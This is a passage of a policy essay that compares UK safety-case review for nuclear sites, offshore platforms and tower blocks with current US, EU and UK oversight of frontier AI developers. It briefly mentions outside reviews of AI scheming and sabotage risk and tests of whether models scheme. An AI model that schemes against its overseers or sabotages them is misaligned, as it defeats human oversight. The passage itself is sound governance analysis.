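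The offshore and high-rise regimes both followed disasters. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit safety cases. The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017 and led Parliament to create the Building Safety Regulator.

| | Nuclear sites | Offshore oil and gas | Residential towers in England |
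|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Health and Safety Executive, with a government environmental regulator | Building Safety Regulator |
| Who writes the case | The company that holds or seeks the site licence | The installation's operator or owner | The "principal accountable person", usually the building's owner or manager |
| Test | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The company has identified all major accident hazards and controls the risks to the same legal standard | The company has taken all reasonable steps to prevent fire spread and structural failure, and to limit the harm |
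| Guidance for reviewers | Safety Assessment Principles and detailed technical guides | Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases | Published guidance on safety case reports |
| Timing | ONR aims for two years for a reactor design and one for a site licence | Operators normally submit at least six months before production starts | Owners have 28 days to apply for a certificate once the regulator asks |
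| How to challenge a refusal | Internal review of the process, then an ombudsman or the courts | Appeal to the Secretary of State | Internal review, then a tribunal |

The nuclear regime has had the most public scrutiny. In February 2025 the Prime Minister announced a taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), made 47 recommendations, many of them about how inspectors use their judgement.

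### When a nuclear risk is low enough

The "as low as reasonably practicable" test, or ALARP, comes from employers' legal duty to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the usual reading, a company may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

ONR applies this test within three bands of risk. Risks in the top band are unacceptable even if reducing them would be very expensive. Those in the middle band are tolerable if they are ALARP, and those in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", so inspectors do not press for further reductions. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles mark the boundaries with nine pairs of numbers. In each pair, the Basic Safety Level is the least that ONR expects of a new facility, and the Basic Safety Objective is the point beyond which it considers scrutiny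 a poor use of its time. The law still requires a company that meets the objective to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

For a member of the public near a site in normal operation, the objective is a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. Fingleton explains that ONR derived this figure from the one-in-a-million chance of death per year that the Health and Safety Executive treats as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small, with a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Dividing one in a million by 5 percent gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts. A transatlantic flight delivers about four times as much, and the average person in the UK receives about 135 times as much every year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

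Anyone can repeat this division and get the same answer, but the result depends on how much risk society should accept and on the uncertain harm from very small doses. Fingleton considers the objective far too strict. Its defenders say it only marks the point where inspectors can stop asking questions, but he replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a target. He also notes that the regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, while estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Companies that kept doses lower than they had to therefore raised expectations for everyone.

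Between the two boundaries, inspectors have to judge what counts as "gross" disproportion. According to Fingleton, a company near the Basic Safety Level can in practice refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit, whereas at the objective the cost only has to match the benefit. If a filter costs £5 million and prevents harm worth £1 million, a company near the Basic Safety Level has to install it, but a company at the objective does not. In between, one inspector might apply a factor of three and let the company refuse the filter, while another might apply a factor of seven and require it, even though both accept the same figures. Inspectors usually lack such figures, because companies base most ALARP assessments on qualitative arguments.

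The courts have not settled the matter. Fingleton reports that some judges have asked whether a precaution is disproportionate and others whether it is grossly so, and that Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called the stricter phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Fingleton proposed dropping "grossly" and listing the factors for deciding what is proportionate, including the likelihood and scale of harm and the cost of preventing it. In its formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK Government instead promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Either change would give inspectors the same words to apply, but a list of factors without weights would still let them disagree about which matters most.

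Fingleton also thinks ministers should decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable, since this is a judgement about what society values. In his view, regulators had to decide because the government had not. The government asked an expert panel to define the terms by June 2026, while keeping the standard radiation model and the legal dose limits. At the end of September, the definitions were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

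Changing the definitions could make verdicts inconsistent over time. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, says that risks which might now stop a licence application could become acceptable. Two companies could then submit the same case two years apart and get different verdicts, with no new evidence about safety. A democratic government is entitled to change its mind about risk, but the first company may already have paid for measures that its competitor can leave out.

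*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to abolish its requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the principle was a fair idea but that the word "reasonable" had created ambiguity. If only numerical limits remained, inspectors would no longer have to judge what is reasonable, so they would have less to disagree about. But companies would lose their legal duty to reduce a dose that was already below the limit, even if they could do so cheaply.

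### How good practice turns into rules

Inspectors start an ALARP judgement by comparing the company's measures with "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods that already control similar risks well. This should make verdicts more consistent, since inspectors use the same examples. ONR's principles and technical guides, which describe much of this practice, are advice to inspectors. The company is supposed to work out which practices are relevant, and it may argue for something different.

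Fingleton found that companies often treat the guides as requirements because they expect this to be the easiest route to approval. Some mistakenly say "regulatory good practice" instead of "relevant good practice". As designers improve on earlier plants, inspectors can come to expect the latest design everywhere, so the requirements grow even where the risk has not. A broad standard then becomes a set of rules, much as the duty to provide a habitable apartment can become a rule about heating. But no legislator chose these rules, and a company may not learn until the review which ones an inspector considers binding.

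One of Fingleton's case studies is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi wanted to build in Britain. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as in other reactors of its type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative they raised was a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. Fingleton says some of these alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after the dispute had taken considerable time and money.

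The final verdict may have been right, but Hitachi could hardly have predicted the process that led to it. The example also shows that inspectors need judgement to use a precedent, because they have to decide whether two designs are similar enough for the same limit to make sense. Fingleton gives the account from the perspective of a company whose design ONR approved, and does not give the inspectors' reasons for taking the lifting risk seriously.

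ONR has started to address the misunderstanding. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced a new policy team and workshops on relevant good practice for inspectors and companies. ONR has since published a policy stressing that good practice is a regulatory concept which the law does not prescribe. It is also revising the Safety Assessment Principles and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

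### When inspectors disagree

ONR has a written procedure for disagreements among its own staff, *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion* (ONR, 2022). An inspector who cannot settle a serious dispute by discussion submits a summary of both views, with the evidence for each and the likely consequences of getting it wrong. Within five working days, an oversight manager appoints an arbitrator, normally someone one level above the people who disagree who has not been closely involved in the matter. The arbitrator meets both sides, takes advice and explains the decision in writing. Anyone who still disagrees has three working days to appeal to a higher level, up to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, whose decision is final. ONR postpones the disputed decision until the process ends.

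This procedure is better than deferring to the most senior person, because the arbitrator has to hear the arguments and give reasons that others can check. But it can only deal with disagreements that people notice. If one inspector is strict at one site and a colleague is lenient at another, neither sees the other's case, so nobody starts the procedure.

The oversight manager keeps a register of these disputes. It could show which questions reviewers disagree on most often, but it could not measure how often they agree because it would leave out disagreements they settled informally.

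### Challenging the regulator

Companies can challenge ONR too, but on narrow grounds. Under its *Decision Review and Appeals Process* (ONR, 2023), a company must show that ONR did not follow its own procedures or the government's code for regulators. It has 21 working days to request a formal review, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector normally answers within 60. If the inspectors followed the correct process, he cannot change their decision, even if he would have judged the case differently. A company that loses pays for the review. It can then ask its Member of Parliament to raise the matter with a minister, go to the ombudsman through the MP, or seek judicial review.

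This appeal protects companies from careless procedure more than from an unusually strict inspector. If an inspector consults the right guides, records her reasons and demands a filter that most of her colleagues would not require, the company has few grounds for appeal. Enforcement notices have a separate appeal route. Fingleton says that companies cannot appeal against improvement and prohibition notices, but ONR's document says that an employment tribunal hears these appeals.

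Companies rarely use the available routes for challenging the regulator. Grant (2025), in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, acknowledges this on ONR's behalf and says ONR is looking for ways to reassure companies that it welcomes challenge. Fingleton thinks companies fear delay and damage to their reputation. Many also lack competitors who would force them to control costs, so adding a safety measure can be easier than arguing about it.

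A company can gain a lot by arguing its case to the regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, persuaded its regulator to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new facility. According to Fingleton, this saved about £94 million and nine months. Another company may have had an equally good argument for modular manufacturing, but it told the taskforce that it had rejected the idea partly because the regulator would not have liked it. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. Outcomes can therefore differ because of the companies as well as the inspectors, and a study of formal verdicts would miss the second company.

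### What official reviews say about consistency

Fingleton concludes that nuclear oversight can be inconsistent between regulators and within a single regulator. Individual inspectors, or the specialists they hire, may focus on minor details and lose sight of the project, and their managers often fail to correct them because nobody reports the problem to them. He does not say how often this happens. He relies on case studies and consultation responses, while American auditors could at least compare the number of findings per reactor in different regions.

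His taskforce was independent of ONR, but much of its evidence came from the companies ONR regulates. The report does not cite the responses or the evidence behind its case studies, because the taskforce wanted people to speak openly, so readers cannot check them. The report makes a good case that inconsistent decisions occur but gives no basis for estimating how common they are.

The clearest example is the Winfrith nuclear site in Dorset, where the operator had been removing asbestos from an old reactor for four years under an approved plan. After what Fingleton describes as a change in regulators, the approval no longer applied and the operator had to obtain its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. The project lost 12 months and about £8.5 million, though the work had not changed. Two assessors seem to have reached different verdicts on the same facts, but they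 disagreed about who needed a licence, which is closer to a question about a rule than to a judgement about a safety case.

Other evidence is more favourable to the regulator. In its evidence to the taskforce, ONR reported that 72 percent of respondents to its 2024 stakeholder survey thought it acted proportionately. The survey was ONR's own and had 150 responses. It also did not measure consistency, since a company may find its own inspector reasonable without knowing how strict other inspectors are. An independent review by Alliance Manchester Business School, which Grant summarises, praised ONR's professionalism and technical expertise but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. If most inspectors share that tendency, their verdicts may be quite consistent but too strict.

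For residential towers, the most prominent official criticism concerns delay. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025) welcomed closer scrutiny of buildings but called the delays in approvals "unacceptable", according to the Fire Industry Association's *Building Safety Regulator Delays "unacceptable" Asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025). The International Fire and Safety Journal's *House of Lords Committee cites cladding delays risking 1.5 million homes target* reports that decisions on building work had taken longer than the statutory limits. These decisions come before construction or major repairs and are separate from the safety case for an occupied tower, but the delays show that a legal deadline does not make a review's timing predictable if the regulator cannot meet it. The delays also affected safety, because residents waited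 longer for builders to remove dangerous cladding.

The government has since moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a new body. ONR has also published revised safety-case guidance meant to produce clearer and more proportionate arguments (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). Mike Finnerty, the Chief Nuclear Inspector, told S&P Global that regulators urgently need to offer more certainty (*'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the reforms have made verdicts more consistent. Wangmo reports that by September 2026 significant progress had been made on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

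### The Nimrod Review and Leveson's criticism

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government. *The Nimrod Review*, his 2009 report, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main danger, that fuel could reach a very hot air duct.

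Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. The people preparing the safety case were therefore documenting a conclusion they already believed. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40 percent of the hazards it had identified were still open. He criticised the company, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice. All three had let the case through, which would have counted as agreement in a study of consistency.

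Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence for this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. To counter this confirmation bias, she would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also points out that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare them or offers opinions about them, with little evidence that they work better than other methods.

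Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists but think reviewers can counteract it. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters part of Assurance 2.0 partly for this reason, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case tried to show the system was unsafe. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. Defenders can also argue that rules do not remove the bias, since a company that wants to pass a prescribed test has just as much reason to interpret the results in its own favour.

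These replies answer Leveson's point about bias better than her point about evidence. A Nimrod reviewer who had seriously looked for ways the aircraft could catch fire might well have found the hot duct, but one accident cannot show how often such reviewers succeed. Haddon-Cave's advice also did not end excessive paperwork. Sixteen years later, Fingleton found that nuclear safety cases had become so long and technical that people could not "see the wood for the trees". Companies and regulators both hired consultants to handle the complexity, and the consultants had little reason to reduce it. The UK Government now wants concise cases that the companies themselves understand. ONR expects the new methods to be fully in use by mid-2027 (*Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, 2026).

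A long safety case can make reviews less consistent because no reviewer can examine thousands of pages equally closely. Two reviewers may sample different parts and find different faults, as American nursing-home inspectors did when they had too many rules to check. With a shorter case, the reviewers are more likely to have at least read the same argument, but it could leave out detail that one of them needs to find a mistake.

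### What carries over to frontier AI

ONR can derive a dose objective from an acceptable chance of death because scientists have studied how radiation causes cancer. Engineers can also estimate how likely a serious accident is by combining records of how often pumps, valves and other components fail. Nobody has a comparable way of converting a model's score on a stealth test into a chance of catastrophe. A regulator of frontier developers could adopt the ALARP test, including the factor of ten, but its reviewers might disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much risk a new monitoring system removes. Agreeing on the factor of ten would then do little to make their verdicts consistent.

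Physical designs also change more slowly than AI models. A nuclear operator updates its safety case when it modifies the plant, and reviews the case periodically over the plant's life of several decades. ONR aims to assess a reactor design within two years if the design is mature and the submission is good. Even that would be too long for an AI model that its developer expects to replace within months. A quicker review would have to rely more on work the developer and reviewers did before the model existed, such as agreeing on what the case must show.

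The number of similar cases varies between the three regimes. The Building Safety Regulator oversees thousands of towers and can compare one with another. Reviewers of new reactors have far fewer cases to compare, since Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. Their position is closer to that of AI reviewers, who could face a dispute like the one over Hitachi's fuel pool. If a regulator accepts its first AI safety case because the developer monitors all of the model's internal activity, reviewers may expect the same monitoring from the next developer, whose model may work differently and need a different safeguard.

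Other parts of these regimes do not depend on failure data. An AI regulator could adopt ONR's procedure for settling internal disputes almost unchanged, and could allow appeals on the substance of a decision as well as the process. It would also face the question of who decides how much risk is tolerable, which Fingleton put to ministers. DeepMind left society to decide which harms count as severe, and its outside reviewers had to choose a threshold themselves. Britain's nuclear inspectors were in much the same position for years, although they knew far more about the risks.

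## How frontier AI developers are assessed today

California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to write down how they manage the most serious risks, publish or submit what they wrote, and report serious incidents. Britain has no such law. No law in the United States or the European Union requires a regulator to approve a frontier model's safety case before release, as ONR does for a nuclear site. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough, sometimes with help from outside reviewers they invite.

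### Duties in the American and European laws

The three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains in more detail how developers can meet the act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act.

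| Law | Duties an assessor can check mainly as rules | Questions that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and review it every year; publish a transparency report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days; keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years | Did the company follow its own framework? Was a statement about catastrophic risk misleading? Did an event count as a critical safety incident? |
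| New York, RAISE Act | Register with the state; publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Did the company follow its own framework? When did it know enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred? |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Did the company substantially comply? |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold; keep technical documentation; submit a framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Has the company identified the systemic risks? Are its safeguards adequate? Has it justified the level of risk it accepts? |

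Once an official has settled what counts as training compute and when the company discovered an incident, she can check most of the items in the middle column by looking at dates and required headings. But almost none of those items depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer could publish every document on time and keep perfect records while releasing a model that any competent reviewer would consider unsafe.

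The state laws do not require any official to decide whether a risk is acceptable. California expects a large developer to review whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but the developer makes that judgement. New York came close to giving this judgement to the state. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a broad standard that the Attorney General and the courts would have had to interpret. The amended act removed that standard.

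The European act sets a broad standard. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, and the Commission can conclude that a provider has not done enough. European officials may therefore have to make the same sort of judgement as a safety-case reviewer, while American state officials mostly check whether a company did what it said it would do.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

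A requirement that a company follow its own framework can work like a rule or a broad standard, depending on what the company wrote. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Common components include capability thresholds, at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without new safeguards, and measures to stop unauthorised people from obtaining the model's weights. Each company decides where to set its thresholds and how precisely to describe them.

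Suppose one company says in its framework that it tests its models every three months for the ability to help make biological weapons, and that it will not release a model scoring above 20 percent until two named safeguards are working. Another company says in its framework that it tests "regularly" and applies safeguards "proportionate to the risk". Both companies go six months without testing, and each then releases a model that scores 25 percent, with only one of the two safeguards working.

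The two companies behaved identically, but the first faces more legal risk because it made a clearer promise. It has broken its framework at least twice and could owe California up to $2 million. The second can argue that every six months is "regular" and that one safeguard is "proportionate", and the Attorney General would have to persuade a court otherwise.

Assessors would probably agree about the first company, because its framework contains numbers. But even one perfectly careful assessor would reach different verdicts on these two similar cases. Better training for assessors would not remove the difference, because it comes from the texts they have to apply.

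Frameworks differ in scope as well as precision. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The framework Meta published in early 2025 did not include loss of control, so Meta could hardly have broken it by neglecting that risk, while a competitor whose framework covered the risk could have broken its own.

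*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 trusts frontier developers to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. Policymakers also learn from what the companies disclose, which should help them write better rules later. If California had prescribed a single framework in 2025, it might have required every company to follow a poor set of tests.

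The fines alone give companies little reason to be vague. For a large frontier developer, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. But an official finding that a company broke its own safety promises could cost it much more in lawsuits and lost customers, so a cautious lawyer might well advise replacing "every three months" with "regularly".

### How far the laws limit the differences

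SB 53 limits vagueness mainly by listing what a framework must cover, so a company cannot leave out a topic it finds awkward. Among other things, the company has to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it chooses safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. But the act does not specify how high a threshold may be or how often a company must test. An Attorney General could argue that a few general phrases about thresholds do not describe them, but she would then be judging how much detail is enough. Singer and colleagues list that question among the choices California still has to make.

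A California developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, though a company can still switch from quarterly testing to testing twice a year if it says why. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every developer whatever its framework contains, so it provides a limited common standard, but a company that says very little can meet it as long as what it says is true and not misleading.

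New York also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves, but it is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Officials there could at least compare the frameworks and notice which ones are too vague to check. In Illinois, an auditor who looks for substantial compliance could overlook small departures from a very precise framework, such as a test run a week late, but not a skipped test. The auditor could do little about a company whose framework is too vague to violate.

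The European code goes furthest. A developer that signs it has to define measurable tiers of risk, say which tiers it accepts, and explain why. Signatories normally also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. But the developer still chooses the tiers, so two companies could accept different levels of risk and both give a reasonable justification.

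Companies can also decline to sign. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act, so even in Europe the Commission may have to assess competitors against different documents.

### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) sets out the main powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the act, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is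 higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

These powers mean that the Commission does not have to judge a developer by the developer's own framework. Even if a company has followed a weak framework perfectly, the Commission can test the model and find that the company has not done enough about a systemic risk. It can demand new safeguards based on such tests only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern", and deciding whether a concern meets that standard requires judgement.

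A developer can also offer commitments in talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The developer must then follow commitments written for it alone, though this time a regulator has agreed to the wording.

A search found no announcement, up to early December 2026, that the Commission had used any of these powers. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the Commission had held the powers for only four months and can request documents without telling the public. Without any announced cases, nobody outside the Commission can yet say how strict or consistent its officials are.

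Martino Lena doubts that access to documents will be enough, because developers make many choices that look technical but depend on values. OpenAI disclosed one such choice in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model and its safety tests. When the model refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as completing the task, assuming the model could have done it. This is a cautious choice, but another developer might choose differently.

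The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks. It completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50.

| How the developer treats refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | (30 + 50) out of 100 | 80% |
| As failures | 30 out of 100 | 30% |
| Leaves them out | 30 out of 50 | 60% |

If the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards above 50 percent, the model needs them under two of these methods but not under the third. An official who compared only the two companies' scores might conclude that the more cautious company had built the more dangerous model.

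Martino Lena thinks the code lets developers decide which choices of this kind are worth explaining. She proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points where such choices arise, and that every developer state what it chose at each point. Developers could still choose differently, but the Office could see which ones are consistent outliers. The Office can already use its power to demand documents to ask about refusals, but an official who does not think to ask will accept the score as it stands.

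### Who will carry out the audits

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, independent auditors will do much of the assessment, and the state will rely heavily on their findings.

It is unclear who these auditors will be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed federal framework, apparently published by OpenAI, that also relies on third-party audits. In June 2026, the institute found that several things the framework needs did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. Building them would take several years. Illinois allows about eighteen months between the signing of the law and the first year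 of audits.

Accounting firms know how to audit a company's records and internal controls, but most have little experience of testing frontier models. Organisations like METR have that experience, but there are few of them. Some already work inside the companies they would be auditing, so somebody will have to decide whether those organisations still count as independent.

The first large audits may instead come from an agreement with a White House task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and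 aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to decide what standards its controls should meet. The standards are internal, so the six auditors could be applying six different sets of standards, just as they would if they were checking safety frameworks. The commitments are also voluntary, and the audits have no deadline. Even so, the auditors will gain experience before the Illinois requirement starts, and those that do this work well will probably be candidates for the Illinois audits.

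In a letter to the US Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had urged Congress to adopt a stricter approach, with binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Mandatory audits would deal with companies that refuse to hire an auditor, but they would make verdicts comparable across companies only if the government also set the standards.

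### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to safety-case review at frontier developers currently comes from organisations with no legal powers. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models since 2025. In its first review, published that October, METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with this conclusion, though not with every part of the argument.

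A reviewer can agree that a risk is very low without agreeing that it is acceptable. METR could check whether Anthropic's estimate followed from the evidence, but no law or regulator had set how low the risk needed to be. If another developer called its risk "low" and a reviewer agreed, readers would not know whether the risk was higher than Anthropic's or the developer had only chosen a different word.

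In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much closer access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

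METR's staff may see as much of Anthropic as a bank examiner sees of a bank, but they are there by invitation and have no common scale for scoring developers. A bank examiner works for the government and scores every bank on the same scale, and a bad score can lead to restrictions on the bank.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

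The four have different specialities. For example, Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, and Goodfire for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Using several methods makes it more likely that somebody will find a given problem, but it also makes disagreement harder to interpret. If one assessor is worried and another is not, they may have looked at different things, as the nurses and dieticians did in American nursing homes.

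METR is the only organisation on both companies' lists, so it is in the best position to compare them. Its published reports might still differ for reasons unrelated to safety. A problem at Anthropic could be reported in full, while a similar problem at OpenAI might fall outside the agreed scope or be reported months later. Readers would need to know the terms of each arrangement before treating a shorter list of problems as a sign that a company is safer.

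Other developers may offer less access. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for instance, worked mainly from the company's published argument. Access can also vary between models at the same company. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but each time the company decided who would assess it.

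### Scoring every framework on the same criteria

Outsiders with no access can still compare what companies have published. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them.

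The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52 percent by adopting the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. The remaining 48 percent is for measures that no company had fully committed to. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate, say what capabilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

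This is the only one of these assessments that applies the same criteria to so many developers, but it assesses only the text. A company could score well by making many promises and keeping none of them, or score poorly because it has not written down its excellent practices. The assessors must also judge how fully a passage meets each criterion, so another team might give somewhat different scores.

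| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | Depends on the scope each assessor agreed with OpenAI | Published frameworks only |
| Method | Has reviewed the company's own risk reports; now also works inside the company | Varies with the assessor's speciality and scope | Scores on 65 criteria |
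| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No company has a say |
| Yardstick | In the risk-report reviews, whether the company's claims about risk hold up | No common yardstick announced | The same criteria for all twelve companies |

Neither kind of assessment lets anyone say with much confidence that one developer is safer than another, because the assessors with the best access do not share a common standard and the team that applied one had no access.

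The scoring also gives companies that care about their public score a reason to put numbers in their frameworks, which conflicts with their legal incentive to leave them out. A limit of 20 percent on a named test, for example, would earn credit with Stelling and colleagues for being specific, but it would also give California's Attorney General something definite to enforce.

### Proposals for Britain

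Britain is still debating whether anyone should have the power to assess frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, points out that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee warns that this arrangement guarantees neither access to models before release nor action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

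That last problem is a disagreement, and there is no procedure like ONR's for settling it. If the AI Security Institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer does not, the developer can release it anyway.

The committee identifies ten gaps. Some could be closed mainly with rules, such as requirements that companies report incidents and give the state access to models. Others would require much more judgement. The committee wants evidence of safety before release, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Somebody would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, as in safety-case review. The committee also suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would be a broad standard.

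The first gap on the list is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds have not been defined. The committee holds that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Fingleton made the same argument about nuclear risk. A published threshold would remove one source of disagreement, because reviewers would no longer have to choose their own definition of severe harm. They could still disagree about whether a model was likely to cross the threshold.

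The committee can only recommend these changes. Ministers normally reply to such a report within two months and do not have to accept any of it.

### Proposals for the United States

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, addresses the lack of a common standard. It names no author or organisation, and a search did not identify who issued it, so it is hard to tell how much political support it has.

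Under the proposal, federal agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy's national laboratories would publish a common hazard scale for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. It would be based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

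Assessors would then make one large judgement, about which level a model belongs to, and could check many of the safeguards as rules. Developers of models at the same level would have to meet the same requirements however they had worded their own frameworks, so they would no longer gain an advantage by writing a vague one.

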